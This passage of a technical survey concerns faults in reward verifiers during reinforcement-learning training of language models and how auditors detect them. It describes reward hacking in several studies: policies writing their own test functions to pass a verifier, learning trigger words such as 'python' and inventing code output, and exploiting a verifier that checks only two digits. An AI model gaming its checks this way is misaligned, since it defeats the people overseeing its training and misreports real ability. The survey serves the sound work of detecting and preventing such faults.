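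Recomputing the rewards reveals a fault only if the second calculation avoids that fault. In the toy pipeline, the scorer's log and the trainer's log agree on all 4,000 rewards because the trainer used the rewards it received, including the zeros caused by timeouts. Running `reward` again on the saved text would mostly reproduce those zeros. Running the checker with a 60-second limit changes 160 rewards from 0 to 1, or 9 percent of all the zeros. The auditor can then work out how the fault affected the updates. For example, in a group with two accepted responses, a correct one that timed out and a wrong one, the applied rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which give the timed-out response an advantage of −1. Under the specification, that response would have had no influence, and the other three would have had advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41.

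Late rollouts can hide the fact that training penalizes answers that are slow to check. By the end of the run, the policy may have switched to decimals or simpler expressions, so timeouts may be rare and the fault would look trivial. Comparing early and late samples would show the change in how the policy writes its answers. False positives, however, spread during training, so late rollouts are the best place to look for them. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward and evaluation results diverge like this, Verma first checks the individual parts of the reward and the policy's behavior.

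Steps five and six are possible only if the team saved the text of its rollouts, as a good run manifest requires. OpenAI did this kind of audit when it scanned its past runs for graded reasoning, after the models had shipped.

### How well curves and records catch planted faults

Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, carried out the fault-planting step on a large scale. They used four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, making a simple robot run, making another hop, and pushing an object with a robot arm. The environment ran outside the trainer's process. At each step it sent an observation and a reward to the trainer, which sent back an action.

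They injected up to 23 kinds of fault into this exchange. Some replaced the reward with zero, the previous step's reward or the reward from a neighboring copy of the environment. Others did the same to observations and actions, or misreported the end of an episode. Each fault changed one value, 1 percent of values or every value it could reach. On the pendulum task, they also tested 0.1 and 10 percent. They trained with PPO and repeated each run with three seeds.

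| Check | What it compares | Faulty runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-curve threshold | The gain in logged return with a minimum fixed in advance | At most 10% on any task, or 33–48% if every value was wrong |
| Seed comparison | The final return with those of ten fault-free seeds | At most 21%, unless every value was wrong |
| Final weights | The weights with those of a fault-free run at the same seed | 888 of 900 |
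| Step ledger | Two records of every step, one kept at the environment and one at the trainer | 585 of 585 |

The curves failed to catch faults because ordinary variation between seeds is about as large as the effect of a small fault. On the pendulum task, changing one value moved the final return by a median of 15 points, while the fault-free seeds had a standard deviation of 11. Some severe faults improved the curve. Rewards in that task are never positive, so replacing them all with zeros produced a logged return of 0, the best possible score. The policies from those runs scored between −1,196 and −1,639 when tested in a fault-free environment.

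Testing the final policies in a clean environment exposed few of the faults that the curve checks missed. Of the 728 runs that had a fault in the exchange and passed both curve checks, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free runs. In these tasks, most of the missed faults did little visible damage to the policy. They still changed its weights in almost every run, and the reward faults changed the logged returns. Someone comparing two algorithms could mistake such a change for a difference between the methods.

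The ledger got a perfect score partly because Gou and Lu define these faults as differences between what one side sent and what the other received, so comparing the two records has to reveal them. More usefully, the ledger raised no false alarms in 81 runs without such a fault, identified the step and field where each fault began, and added a median of 3 percent to training time on the pendulum task. It also worked when the environment and the trainer ran on different machines, where rounding differences make it impossible to compare weights byte for byte.

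A ledger doesn't cover errors in the trainer's own log. Those can be caught with a separate record of each episode's length and return, kept at the environment. This record exposed every log fault planted to test it, whereas a similar record on the trainer's side missed faults in what the environment had sent.

The paper's list of faults from real software suggests that the planted faults are realistic. RLlib, a widely used reinforcement learning library, gave an agent a reward of 0 instead of the environment's reward if the agent had no previous observation. Tianshou, another library, dropped rewards that an agent earned while its opponent was moving. In one mode of Gymnasium 1.3, a standard collection of environments, the episode statistics left out the first reward of nearly every episode and, like the other two faults, this raised no error.

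In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on arithmetic problems with OpenRLHF and injected 16 kinds of fault, including inflated rewards, empty responses and noisy advantages. Their detector learns from healthy runs how reward, KL divergence, response length and other logged quantities normally develop. It caught 79 percent of runs with obvious faults and 59 percent of those with subtle ones.

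These rates are far better than those for the simple curve checks, but the two experiments included different faults. Zhang and colleagues kept a faulty run only if its curves showed the pattern they expected from the fault, which excludes silent faults. The published precision implies one false alarm in their 11 healthy runs, or 9 percent, but with so few runs the true rate could be much higher. Automatic repair worked less well than detection. It reduced the fault's severity in 46 percent of attempts, and the median attempt made the run slightly worse.

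### A ledger for language-model training

Gou and Lu used small policies that receive a reward at every step, and they caution that their results may not hold for sparse rewards. Language models usually get one reward per rollout, and under GRPO a wrong reward also shifts the advantages of the rest of the group. The finding that most faults did little damage may therefore not apply to them. Learning curves are probably a weak check for language models too, since their training results also vary widely between seeds. Comparing final weights is rarely practical, because inference engines don't reliably produce the same text twice.

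The ledger would carry over with few changes. The verifier's side would record the rollout's identifier, the text and reference answer it received, the score it returned and whether the check finished. The trainer's side would record the identifier, the sampled text, the intended reference answer and the reward used to compute the advantage. A program could match the two records by identifier and compare hashes (short fingerprints) of the texts to save space. If the trainer deliberately changes the text or reward, for example by removing the reasoning or adding a length penalty, the comparison has to apply the same change first.

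Such a ledger would have caught several faults described earlier. In the rllm exercise, the trainer would have recorded a response and the verifier an empty string. The ledger would also have exposed reference answers matched to the wrong questions and reasoning sent to a grader in violation of the specification. It would miss a verifier that rejects correct fractions or a test suite that accepts wrong patches, because the trainer and verifier would record the same wrong score. It would also miss an error in the KL gradient, which occurs after the ledger's last entry.

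In the toy pipeline, whether the comparison catches the fault depends on where the team records the verifier's result. If the team wraps the `reward` function, both sides record 0 and the comparison misses the fault. If the team wraps `check`, one side records a timeout and the other records 0, so the comparison reveals the fault on the first slow answer.

### Recomputing scores from published logs

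Anyone who has a run's raw logs can do the recomputation step without training anything. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated scores on two public leaderboards for AI agents, HAL and τ²-bench, and found four faults. In each case the software had produced a plausible number without raising an error:

| What the leaderboard published | What the software did | Size of the error |
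|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of HAL's general-purpose agent on airline customer service | Stored ungraded episodes as failures | 30% instead of 43% |
| Cost of each HAL run | Counted some model calls twice | Exactly double in 70 of 134 runs |
| Actions the agent took | Added the grader's own actions to the agent's record | 68% of 2,334 records |
| τ²-bench scores recalculated with newer grading code | Rebuilt some environments without the user's tools | Drops of 59 to 82 points in four files |

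The first error is much like the toy timeout. The benchmark graded an episode only if it ended in a particular way, and the general agent's episodes often ended differently. The grader ran on 51 percent of the general agent's episodes, compared with 98 percent for an agent program written for the benchmark. The general agent trailed by 13 points on tasks that involve the airline's database, but the two tied when Liu graded every episode under the benchmark's own rule.

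However, much of the correction comes from a lenient rule that passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged on tasks that only require looking something up. On tasks that require a change, the general agent's accuracy rose from 28 to 33 percent. This smaller gain is better evidence that solved tasks were recorded as failures, because the agent's own actions included the required change in all 23 additional passes.

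Liu recommends that every published score include the share of episodes that reached the grader. Readers who saw a figure of 51 percent would have known immediately that something was wrong, and the same count exposes the toy fault. Ungraded episodes would do more damage in training than on a leaderboard, because the policy would learn to avoid whatever behavior led to them.

The grader's actions got into the agents' records because the benchmark replays the reference solution in the same environment the agent used. In 58 records the agent had called no tools, yet the record contained the complete correct sequence of calls. A team that fine-tuned a model on these records would have trained it partly on the reference solutions. Liu suggests labeling each action with whoever produced it.

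Recomputation needs checking too. Liu's first audit missed 73 graded episodes because it looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record, and in those episodes the actions appeared in the middle. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three of their errors within five weeks and added notices to the site, but did not change the archived numbers.

### Spending a limited number of strong checks

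Recomputing every reward can be impractical if the better check is slow or requires a person. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how to use a limited number of such checks during GRPO. In its LeetCode environment, the routine verifier has a known weakness, since it runs any `run_tests` function that the policy writes. A stronger verifier runs the problem's real tests, but only on responses that the weak one accepted. Training began from a model that already cheated in about 24 percent of rollouts.

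They chose which responses to check by considering how GRPO uses the reward. In a group of 16, the advantage of an accepted response depends on how many others the verifier accepts:

| Accepted responses in the group | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 12 | 0.56 |

An undetected cheat does the most harm in groups where few responses pass, so the method checks whole groups, from fewest passes to most, until its budget runs out.

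Scoring a detected cheat as an ordinary failure may not discourage it. In this environment, an accepted response earns 3.5 and an ordinary failure earns 0.5. Suppose a group contains four cheats and twelve ordinary failures. Lowering the cheats' reward to 0.5 makes all the rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Lowering it to −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it, exactly reverses the original advantages and makes the cheats less likely.

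| Which accepted responses were checked | Cheating in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single responses at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | Close to 0% |

The three methods used the same penalty, and each could check a third of the accepted responses. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first also needed only about half as many checks in total, because the number of accepted responses fell as cheating disappeared. This method failed in both runs when it could check only 10 percent of accepted responses, but 20 percent was enough. In a second environment, its held-out accuracy was within about two points of that from checking every accepted response, and it used 28 percent as many checks.

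This is strong evidence that the choice of rollouts matters, but it covers only models of 3 and 4 billion parameters and cheats that the strong verifier reliably recognizes. If the strong verifier missed a kind of cheat, training would push the policy towards it.

The selected sample is also a poor basis for estimating how common cheating is. In the first five steps, 55 to 63 percent of the targeted checks found a cheat, compared with 44 to 46 percent of checks on randomly chosen groups. An auditor who wants both a correction and an estimate needs a separate random sample.

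The wrong rewards in the toy pipeline are zeros, so an auditor who checks only accepted responses will never find the fault. To find false negatives, the auditor has to sample rejected responses, and can start with groups where almost every response passes. A wrong rejection does the most harm there, because a lone rejected response in a group of 16 has an advantage of −3.75.

### Checking a repair

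Rerunning the old test cases after fixing a fault shows whether the repaired code handles them correctly, but it can't show how a policy trained on the new reward will behave. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this limit for learned rewards in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

One proof concerns a reward model with a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, and a repair that removes it. Auditors score a fixed set of responses with the old and the new reward. The proof's four situations differ only in the reference model from which training starts. The fixed set and every score calculated on it are identical in all four, even if the auditors know the true quality of each response. Yet the repair succeeds in the first situation, succeeds while another bias grows in the second, only moves the bias in the third, and lowers true quality without moving the bias in the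 fourth.

As a simplified example, suppose a reward model gives one point per unit of length and one per unit of expressed confidence, and a team removes the length term. If length and confidence are correlated in the reference model's responses, the length term was also shifting the policy's average confidence. When both features are normally distributed, that shift equals their covariance divided by the KL coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, removing the length term leaves average confidence unchanged if the covariance is zero, but raises it by 0.5 if the covariance is −0.5. The fixed set contains the same responses in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

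Lamparth and colleagues also prove that adding responses from two policies, one trained on the old reward and one on the repaired reward, is enough to tell the outcomes apart if auditors can measure true quality and every other feature that might change. In practice, the paper recommends a short GRPO run, or picking the highest-scoring of several samples, with at least two different reference models. Teams should then report changes in length, confidence and flattery. The test can still miss a bias that moves to an unmeasured feature.

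Their experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model found side effects that a fixed set would miss. The strongest length penalty shortened responses from 204 to 170 tokens on average, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty was responsible. It is less clear whether accuracy fell because of misplaced confidence or because the model had less room to answer.

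Auditors can also miss a problem because of how they average over the audit set. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Across all responses, the correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favored shorter answers, and in three of them this new bias was larger than the old one. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so the second measurement is the relevant one.

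The same reasoning applies to the toy pipeline, although its fault is a bug rather than a learned bias. If the team leaves timeouts unscored instead of scoring them 0, the old rollouts will all get the intended scores. But the new rule lets a policy avoid a zero by causing a timeout, and the old rollouts would contain few such attempts. To check for this, the team would need to do a short new run and count the timeouts among wrong answers.

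### Language models as code auditors

Tracing the code is slow work, and language models can do some of it. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested 22 models on finding places where a paper's code differs from its description. The 92 real differences came from GitHub issues and reproduction attempts, and about a quarter concerned the loss function. In one example, the code applied a function the paper did not mention, which limited two of a network's parameters to values between 0 and 1. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7 percent of the real differences.

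The models were usually right when they reported a difference between the paper and the code, but they missed more than half of the differences. They had particular trouble when the paper left out something the code did, which is common in reward code. The test may be easier than a real audit. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 helped confirm which differences to include, so the test may contain fewer differences that such models find hard to recognize. It also excludes ordinary bugs, such as a crash handler that returns the wrong default.

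In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured both missed faults and false alarms. In the main test, an OpenAI model reviewed code that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written. Running tests on the programs determined which were faulty. The reviewer read each program eight times, and a program was flagged if any reading produced a serious objection.

| Code and instructions | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
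|---|---|---|
| Short Python functions | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Scientific code, with the whole research problem as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| The same code, with only the relevant step as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% |

The faulty Python functions had already passed a set of visible tests, so they were harder to catch than typical bugs. This makes them a fair comparison for silent reward faults, which also go unnoticed in ordinary use. A single reading caught 10.7 percent of the faulty functions. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, caught 32.7 percent with four readings but also flagged 10.7 percent of correct functions.

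Suppose a reward path has 50 functions, two of them faulty, and a reviewer performs as in the first row. The reviewer would flag an average of 0.6 faulty functions and about 8 correct ones. Someone would have to investigate every flag, and at least one fault would most likely remain.

The instructions changed the results considerably. For the scientific code, the reviewer often faulted programs for not solving the whole problem when their authors had been asked for only one step. For the short functions, the first three reviewers never flagged 57 faulty programs, and two models classified 44 of those as involving behavior the written task didn't specify. A reviewer can't recognize a wrong default for timeouts if nobody has written down the right one, which is another reason to start with the specification.

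Dong also compared a model with a simple program that checks whether the numbers in a scientific report match the results file and the run log. The program caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their files, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all had the same wrong number. The model flagged 23 of those 25, mostly by working out the correct number from the code. In one case it calculated a KL divergence of 1 where the report gave 1,000. A step ledger has the same limitation as the matching program, so a model's review could complement it.

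The model flagged 12 of the 74 reports that Dong had meant to be correct, and 8 of those objections were right. The other 4 were false alarms, based on wrong calculations or on a syntax error that did not exist.

False alarms can be much more common than this. *Beyond the Text* (2026) tested ways of checking whether AI-written papers match their code. A method that only read the material found every inconsistent repository, but its accuracy was 31 percent. The published percentages fit a set of 96 repositories, 28 of them inconsistent. If those counts are right, this method flagged 94 repositories, while the paper's own system, ReAgent, flagged 39, of which 23 were inconsistent. The ReAgent figures are for its reading stage, so they don't measure how much running the code at a later stage helped.

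*Detailed Code Audit Report*, published by Agents4Science, a conference for research done by AI systems, shows what running the code can add to an audit. The report is unsigned and reads like a model's work. It found that the evaluation code in a reinforcement learning project used only the last layer of the trained network. It concluded that the code would choose actions from wrong values, so the reported results might not reflect what the network had learned.

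The fault is real, but its consequence is probably different from the one the review describes. According to the review, the last layer takes 64 inputs and the code passes it a state with 14. This mismatch should raise an error immediately, so the line could not have produced any results. Running it once would have shown whether it fails.

Teams can spend less time on false alarms by asking a model to support each finding with a test that lists an input, its intended reward under the specification, and the reward the code returns. A script can then run the tests and discard every finding where the code already returns the intended reward. Someone still has to check that the intended reward in each test matches the specification, since the model may have misinterpreted it.

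## How much a faulty reward changes the trained model

Some faults that an audit finds barely change the trained model, while others ruin it, and the error rate alone isn't enough to predict which will happen. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the outcome depends more on whether the policy can learn to trigger an error than on how often the error occurs.

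### What errors do to the policy gradient

A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the response is correct. They are systematic if it also depends on something else about the response, such as its format or a particular word. To see why this matters, write the applied reward as r + e, where r is the intended reward and e is the error. The policy gradient then has two parts:

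∇E[r + e] = ∇E[r] + ∇E[e]

Suppose a verifier randomly accepts a fraction a of wrong responses and rejects a fraction b of correct ones. The average error is a for a wrong response and −b for a correct one, so E[e] = a − (a + b) E[r]. The constant has no gradient, which leaves

∇E[r + e] = (1 − a − b) ∇E[r]

Errors in the reward multiply the average update by 1 − a − b. With error rates of a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the update still points in the right direction but has 70 percent of its normal size. This factor is Youden's J, the statistic that General Reasoning adopted for its cryptography environment. When J is 0, the average update vanishes, and when J is negative, training makes correct responses less likely.

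GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which weakens the signal further on hard problems. With the same error rates and a large group, the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses shrinks to 70 percent of its error-free value if half of the policy's attempts succeed, and to 56 percent if only a tenth do.

Suppose the verifier accepts every response that contains the word "python". The error e is 1 for wrong responses with that word and 0 for all others, so its gradient makes wrong responses with the word more likely. Increasing the batch size gives a more precise estimate of this bias but does not remove it.

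### How much random error training tolerates

*Rate or Fate?*, a theoretical analysis, predicts that random errors slow learning without lowering the final accuracy, as long as J is positive. Some experiments come close to this prediction. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped all the rewards for 40 percent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. At 50 percent, where J is zero, the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

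*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested reward noise on programming tasks. Flipping every reward in up to 15 percent of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, but flipping 10 percent of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Individual flips probably do more harm because they reach more groups. With eight rollouts per group, 57 percent of groups would contain at least one flip. A group of eight correct responses normally has no effect on the policy, but flipping the reward of one response gives that response an advantage of −2.65.

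That experiment drew new errors each time the policy met a prompt, whereas a real verifier that rejects an answer format rejects it every time. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that responses to one prompt also tend to share a format. It measured how closely errors agree within groups of eight responses, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and Gupta and Joshi report a result of 0.53. Differences in the prompts' difficulty may explain part of this agreement. When errors agree across a whole group, averaging over its responses can't cancel them.

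The prediction about final accuracy also fails in practice. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K with noisy rewards and tried to close the accuracy gap by sampling more rollouts per prompt, but the gap persisted. A KL penalty can make such a gap permanent, because multiplying the reward by J has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty coefficient by J. In the earlier example with two answers and a coefficient of 0.1, the best policy gave the wrong answer about 0.005 percent of the time. With J = 0.3, that rises to nearly 5 percent, however long training lasts.

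Studies disagree about whether random false negatives or random false positives reduce accuracy more. The GSM8K study found that accuracy fell faster with false negatives. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) found that false positives did more harm on programming tasks. At J = 0.3, accuracy was 14.6 percent with mostly false positives and 16.0 percent with mostly false negatives, compared with 20.8 percent with clean rewards.

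### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted both kinds of error in an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two base models for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then measured accuracy on 500 new problems:

| Planted error | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
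| None, after training | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

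The policy could avoid the systematic false negative by dropping the marker, and it lost almost nothing. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models still improved after a delay.

Accepting near misses stopped progress early. By about step 50, nearly every rollout received the full reward, so the rewards within each group no longer separated right answers from close ones. The two trigger words had different effects because the policies learned different habits along with them. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and mostly reasoned as before, while the one rewarded for "python" wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output.

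To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues measured how often a phrase appears before training and how responses containing it score under the true reward, compared with others to the same question. They call the average difference, expressed as an advantage, the conditional advantage. They then trained separate models with different phrases as the trigger:

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
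|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The first phrase led the policy to repeat its prompt instead of answering. The second was just as bad a sign but rarer, and it faded before the false rewards could reinforce it. An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can use rollouts of the untrained model to estimate how common it is and how bad a sign it is, if they can reliably check a sample of those rollouts.

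A verifier that makes fewer errors can still produce a worse model. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right value, it made fewer errors at the start, but training ended worse, apparently because the reward pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate. A flaw that ruins training for one model can also leave another unaffected. The flaw triggered by the word "python" had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model because that model never wrote the word.

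### Where training fails

Planted triggers show what can happen, but they don't show how training moves from useful progress to failure. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze this transition for a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of responses that it accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. The policy's true accuracy is p(1 − q), and it falls while the reward rises whenever

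p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p)

For example, if p rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while q rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the average reward rises by 10 points but accuracy drops from 35 to 33 percent. The last row of this table comes from a simulation with a simple policy, in which the result depended on the initial value of q. The other rows come from Egashira's experiments and from studies in Gupta and Joshi's review.

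| Error | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped rewards for whole questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 40% of questions | Loss of about 4 points |
| | 50% | No learning |
| The same, Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | Collapse |
| False reward for "python" | 50% of the times it appears | Close to clean training |
| | 80% | Long delay, but no complete collapse |
| | 100% | Collapse |
| Errors of a language-model judge | Accuracy of 92% or more | Policy improves |
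| | Accuracy of 81% or less | Policy ends below its starting point |
| Wrong share of accepted responses at the start, simulation | 10% | Accuracy rises |
| | 30% | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| | 50% | Accuracy falls throughout |

These levels depend on the model and the task, so they are not general limits. The average reward explains the "python" rows. If the false reward comes half the time, a wrong response with the word earns 0.5 on average, still less than the 1 a correct response earns. If the false reward always comes, both earn 1, and inventing the output of some code is easier than answering correctly.

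Moya and colleagues also trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of responses, but only 2.2 percent of responses were correct. The verifier was easy to exploit because every prompt contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits, and the model had already been trained to copy it. The experiment shows that a large gap between reward and accuracy is possible, but it doesn't measure how often such gaps occur.

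No monitor could have detected this from the prompts, responses and verifier scores alone. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. Someone who knows the rules could supply the missing information about correctness by reading the responses. Accuracy reached 95.2 percent when the trainer received correct labels for a quarter of the accepted responses and used them to adjust its updates.

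A trusted check can also run too rarely to prevent damage. Egashira and colleagues switched to the perfect verifier at regular intervals. Using it once every ten steps removed most of the damage from near misses and from the trigger "Certainly", but preventing the collapse from the trigger "python" required using it every second step. In most cases, the policy kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

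### Tests that are leaky by accident

These experiments used planted errors, and errors in existing test suites may be harder to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested this with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. One group of runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per task. The other used roughly a hundred extra tests per task from a later project, MBPP+. Both groups trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five seeds each. Zhang registered the main analysis before running the experiment.

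| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra training reward with the original tests | 8.37 points |
| Held-out advantage of training with the extra tests | 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74) |
| Largest loss that the registered test would tolerate | 1.5 points |
| Upper bound on the loss (one-sided, 95%) | 0.75 points |

This non-inferiority test rules out a loss of 1.5 points or more from the original tests, but does not show that the two rewards are equivalent. With five seeds, the experiment could not reliably detect a true difference of about 0.2 to 1.5 points.

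The 1.5-point margin is also wide for such short training. The runs gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on a second benchmark, so a loss of that size would have erased most of the improvement. The upper bound of 0.75 is more reassuring, but it is still about a third of the average gain.

The amount of faulty reward was also small. Around 15 percent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and that share stayed roughly flat during training. But the extra tests reject some acceptable code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and found that 48 percent were wrong, which is about 7 percent of all rewarded programs. The experiment therefore compares two imperfect rewards, one of which rewarded somewhat more bad code.

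The wrong programs also had little in common for the policy to learn. On the task that most persistently produced them, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which tasks would have more false rewards given later, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

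Two other model families also stayed within the 1.5-point margin, and false rewards did not grow when training continued to 800 steps. This is good evidence that ordinary gaps in tests do little harm to small models in short runs, but much weaker evidence about large models that train for longer and can search for a weakness. The average may also hide some damage, since the runs with the original tests ended 1.60 points behind on held-out tasks with leaky tests, compared with 0.03 on other tasks. Zhang found this pattern only after seeing the data, and it did not replicate cleanly in the other families.

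Wrong reference answers seem to do more harm than these gaps in tests. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced correct references with a model's own wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The true effect may be larger, because 16.4 percent of the supposedly wrong answers were actually correct.

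### Improvement under random and wrong rewards

Some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to the answer. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, starting from 49.4 percent accuracy on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
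| Agreement with an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| 1 or 0 at random | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

The gains came partly from a habit that the model already had. In 65 percent of its answers it wrote Python code to help with its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were more accurate. Training raised the share to around 90 percent or more with every wrong or random reward. Other models had different habits:

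| Model | Answers with code before training | Accuracy with code / without | Change when told to use Python | Effect of random or wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65% | 61% / 35% | +15.0 points | Large gains |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 40% / 62% | −19.4 points | Clear gain from wrong answers |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98% | 21% / 40% | −2.8 points | Flat or worse |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | no code | −21.6 points | Mostly flat or worse |

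A random reward can have a consistent effect because the trainer limits the size of updates. When it makes several updates on one batch, the limit stops them from further raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20 percent, but doesn't stop them from lowering it. A token that starts at a probability of 0.1 reaches the limit at 0.12, but one that starts at 0.9 never reaches it, because a probability can't exceed 1. Overall, this favors what the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, the consistent gain disappeared, and individual runs improved or got worse by chance.

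*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao's own results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ends, also fit this explanation. The weaker rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes the gains to memorization, which it traces to particular layers of the network.

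*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It argues that the bias from the update limit is too small to teach a model anything, and it reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, which it links to the strength of the starting model. The studies differ in prompts, models and limits, so they don't settle the cause. Contamination and the update limit could also work together, since a drift towards familiar text could make a model produce memorized solutions more often. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any genuine improvement in capability.

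A rising benchmark score therefore doesn't show that the trainer applied the intended reward. If a team training Qwen2.5-Math-7B forgot to replace the random placeholder rewards in OpenRLHF's template, it might see the model's score rise by 20 points and conclude that its reward worked. Lambert, a co-author of the study, warns in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that a buggy verifier can steer a policy much as random rewards do. A control run with deliberately random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on the reward, especially if the team also tests a second model family and a benchmark newer than both models.

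Ai2's DR Tulu, an open model that searches the web to write research reports, is a less controlled example. Its training run kept improving after its search credits ran out. This could be because the model got better at writing or at using what it already knew, neither of which requires a working search tool.

### Reward errors that help

An error can even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze how a policy gradient divides probability among possible responses. In their simplest case, the pressure on a response is its probability multiplied by its advantage. Suppose the policy has three responses to choose from:

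| Response | Probability | True reward | Pressure with the true reward | Pressure if the mediocre response earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | +0.008 | +0.010 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | 0.5 | +0.102 | −0.003 |
| Bad | 0.69 | 0 | −0.110 | −0.007 |

With the true reward, training reinforces the mediocre response twelve times as fast as the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck near such a response for an arbitrarily long time. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a low reward can therefore help the policy reach the best one sooner. This can happen only if the mediocre response has a higher true reward than the policy's initial average and is initially more likely than the best response.

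The theory also identifies harmless errors. A wrong reward that is below the policy's initial average usually does no damage, because the policy moves away from that response anyway, unless the response is actually the best one. An error on a very improbable response also has little effect, but the probability below which the theory guarantees this shrinks exponentially with training time.

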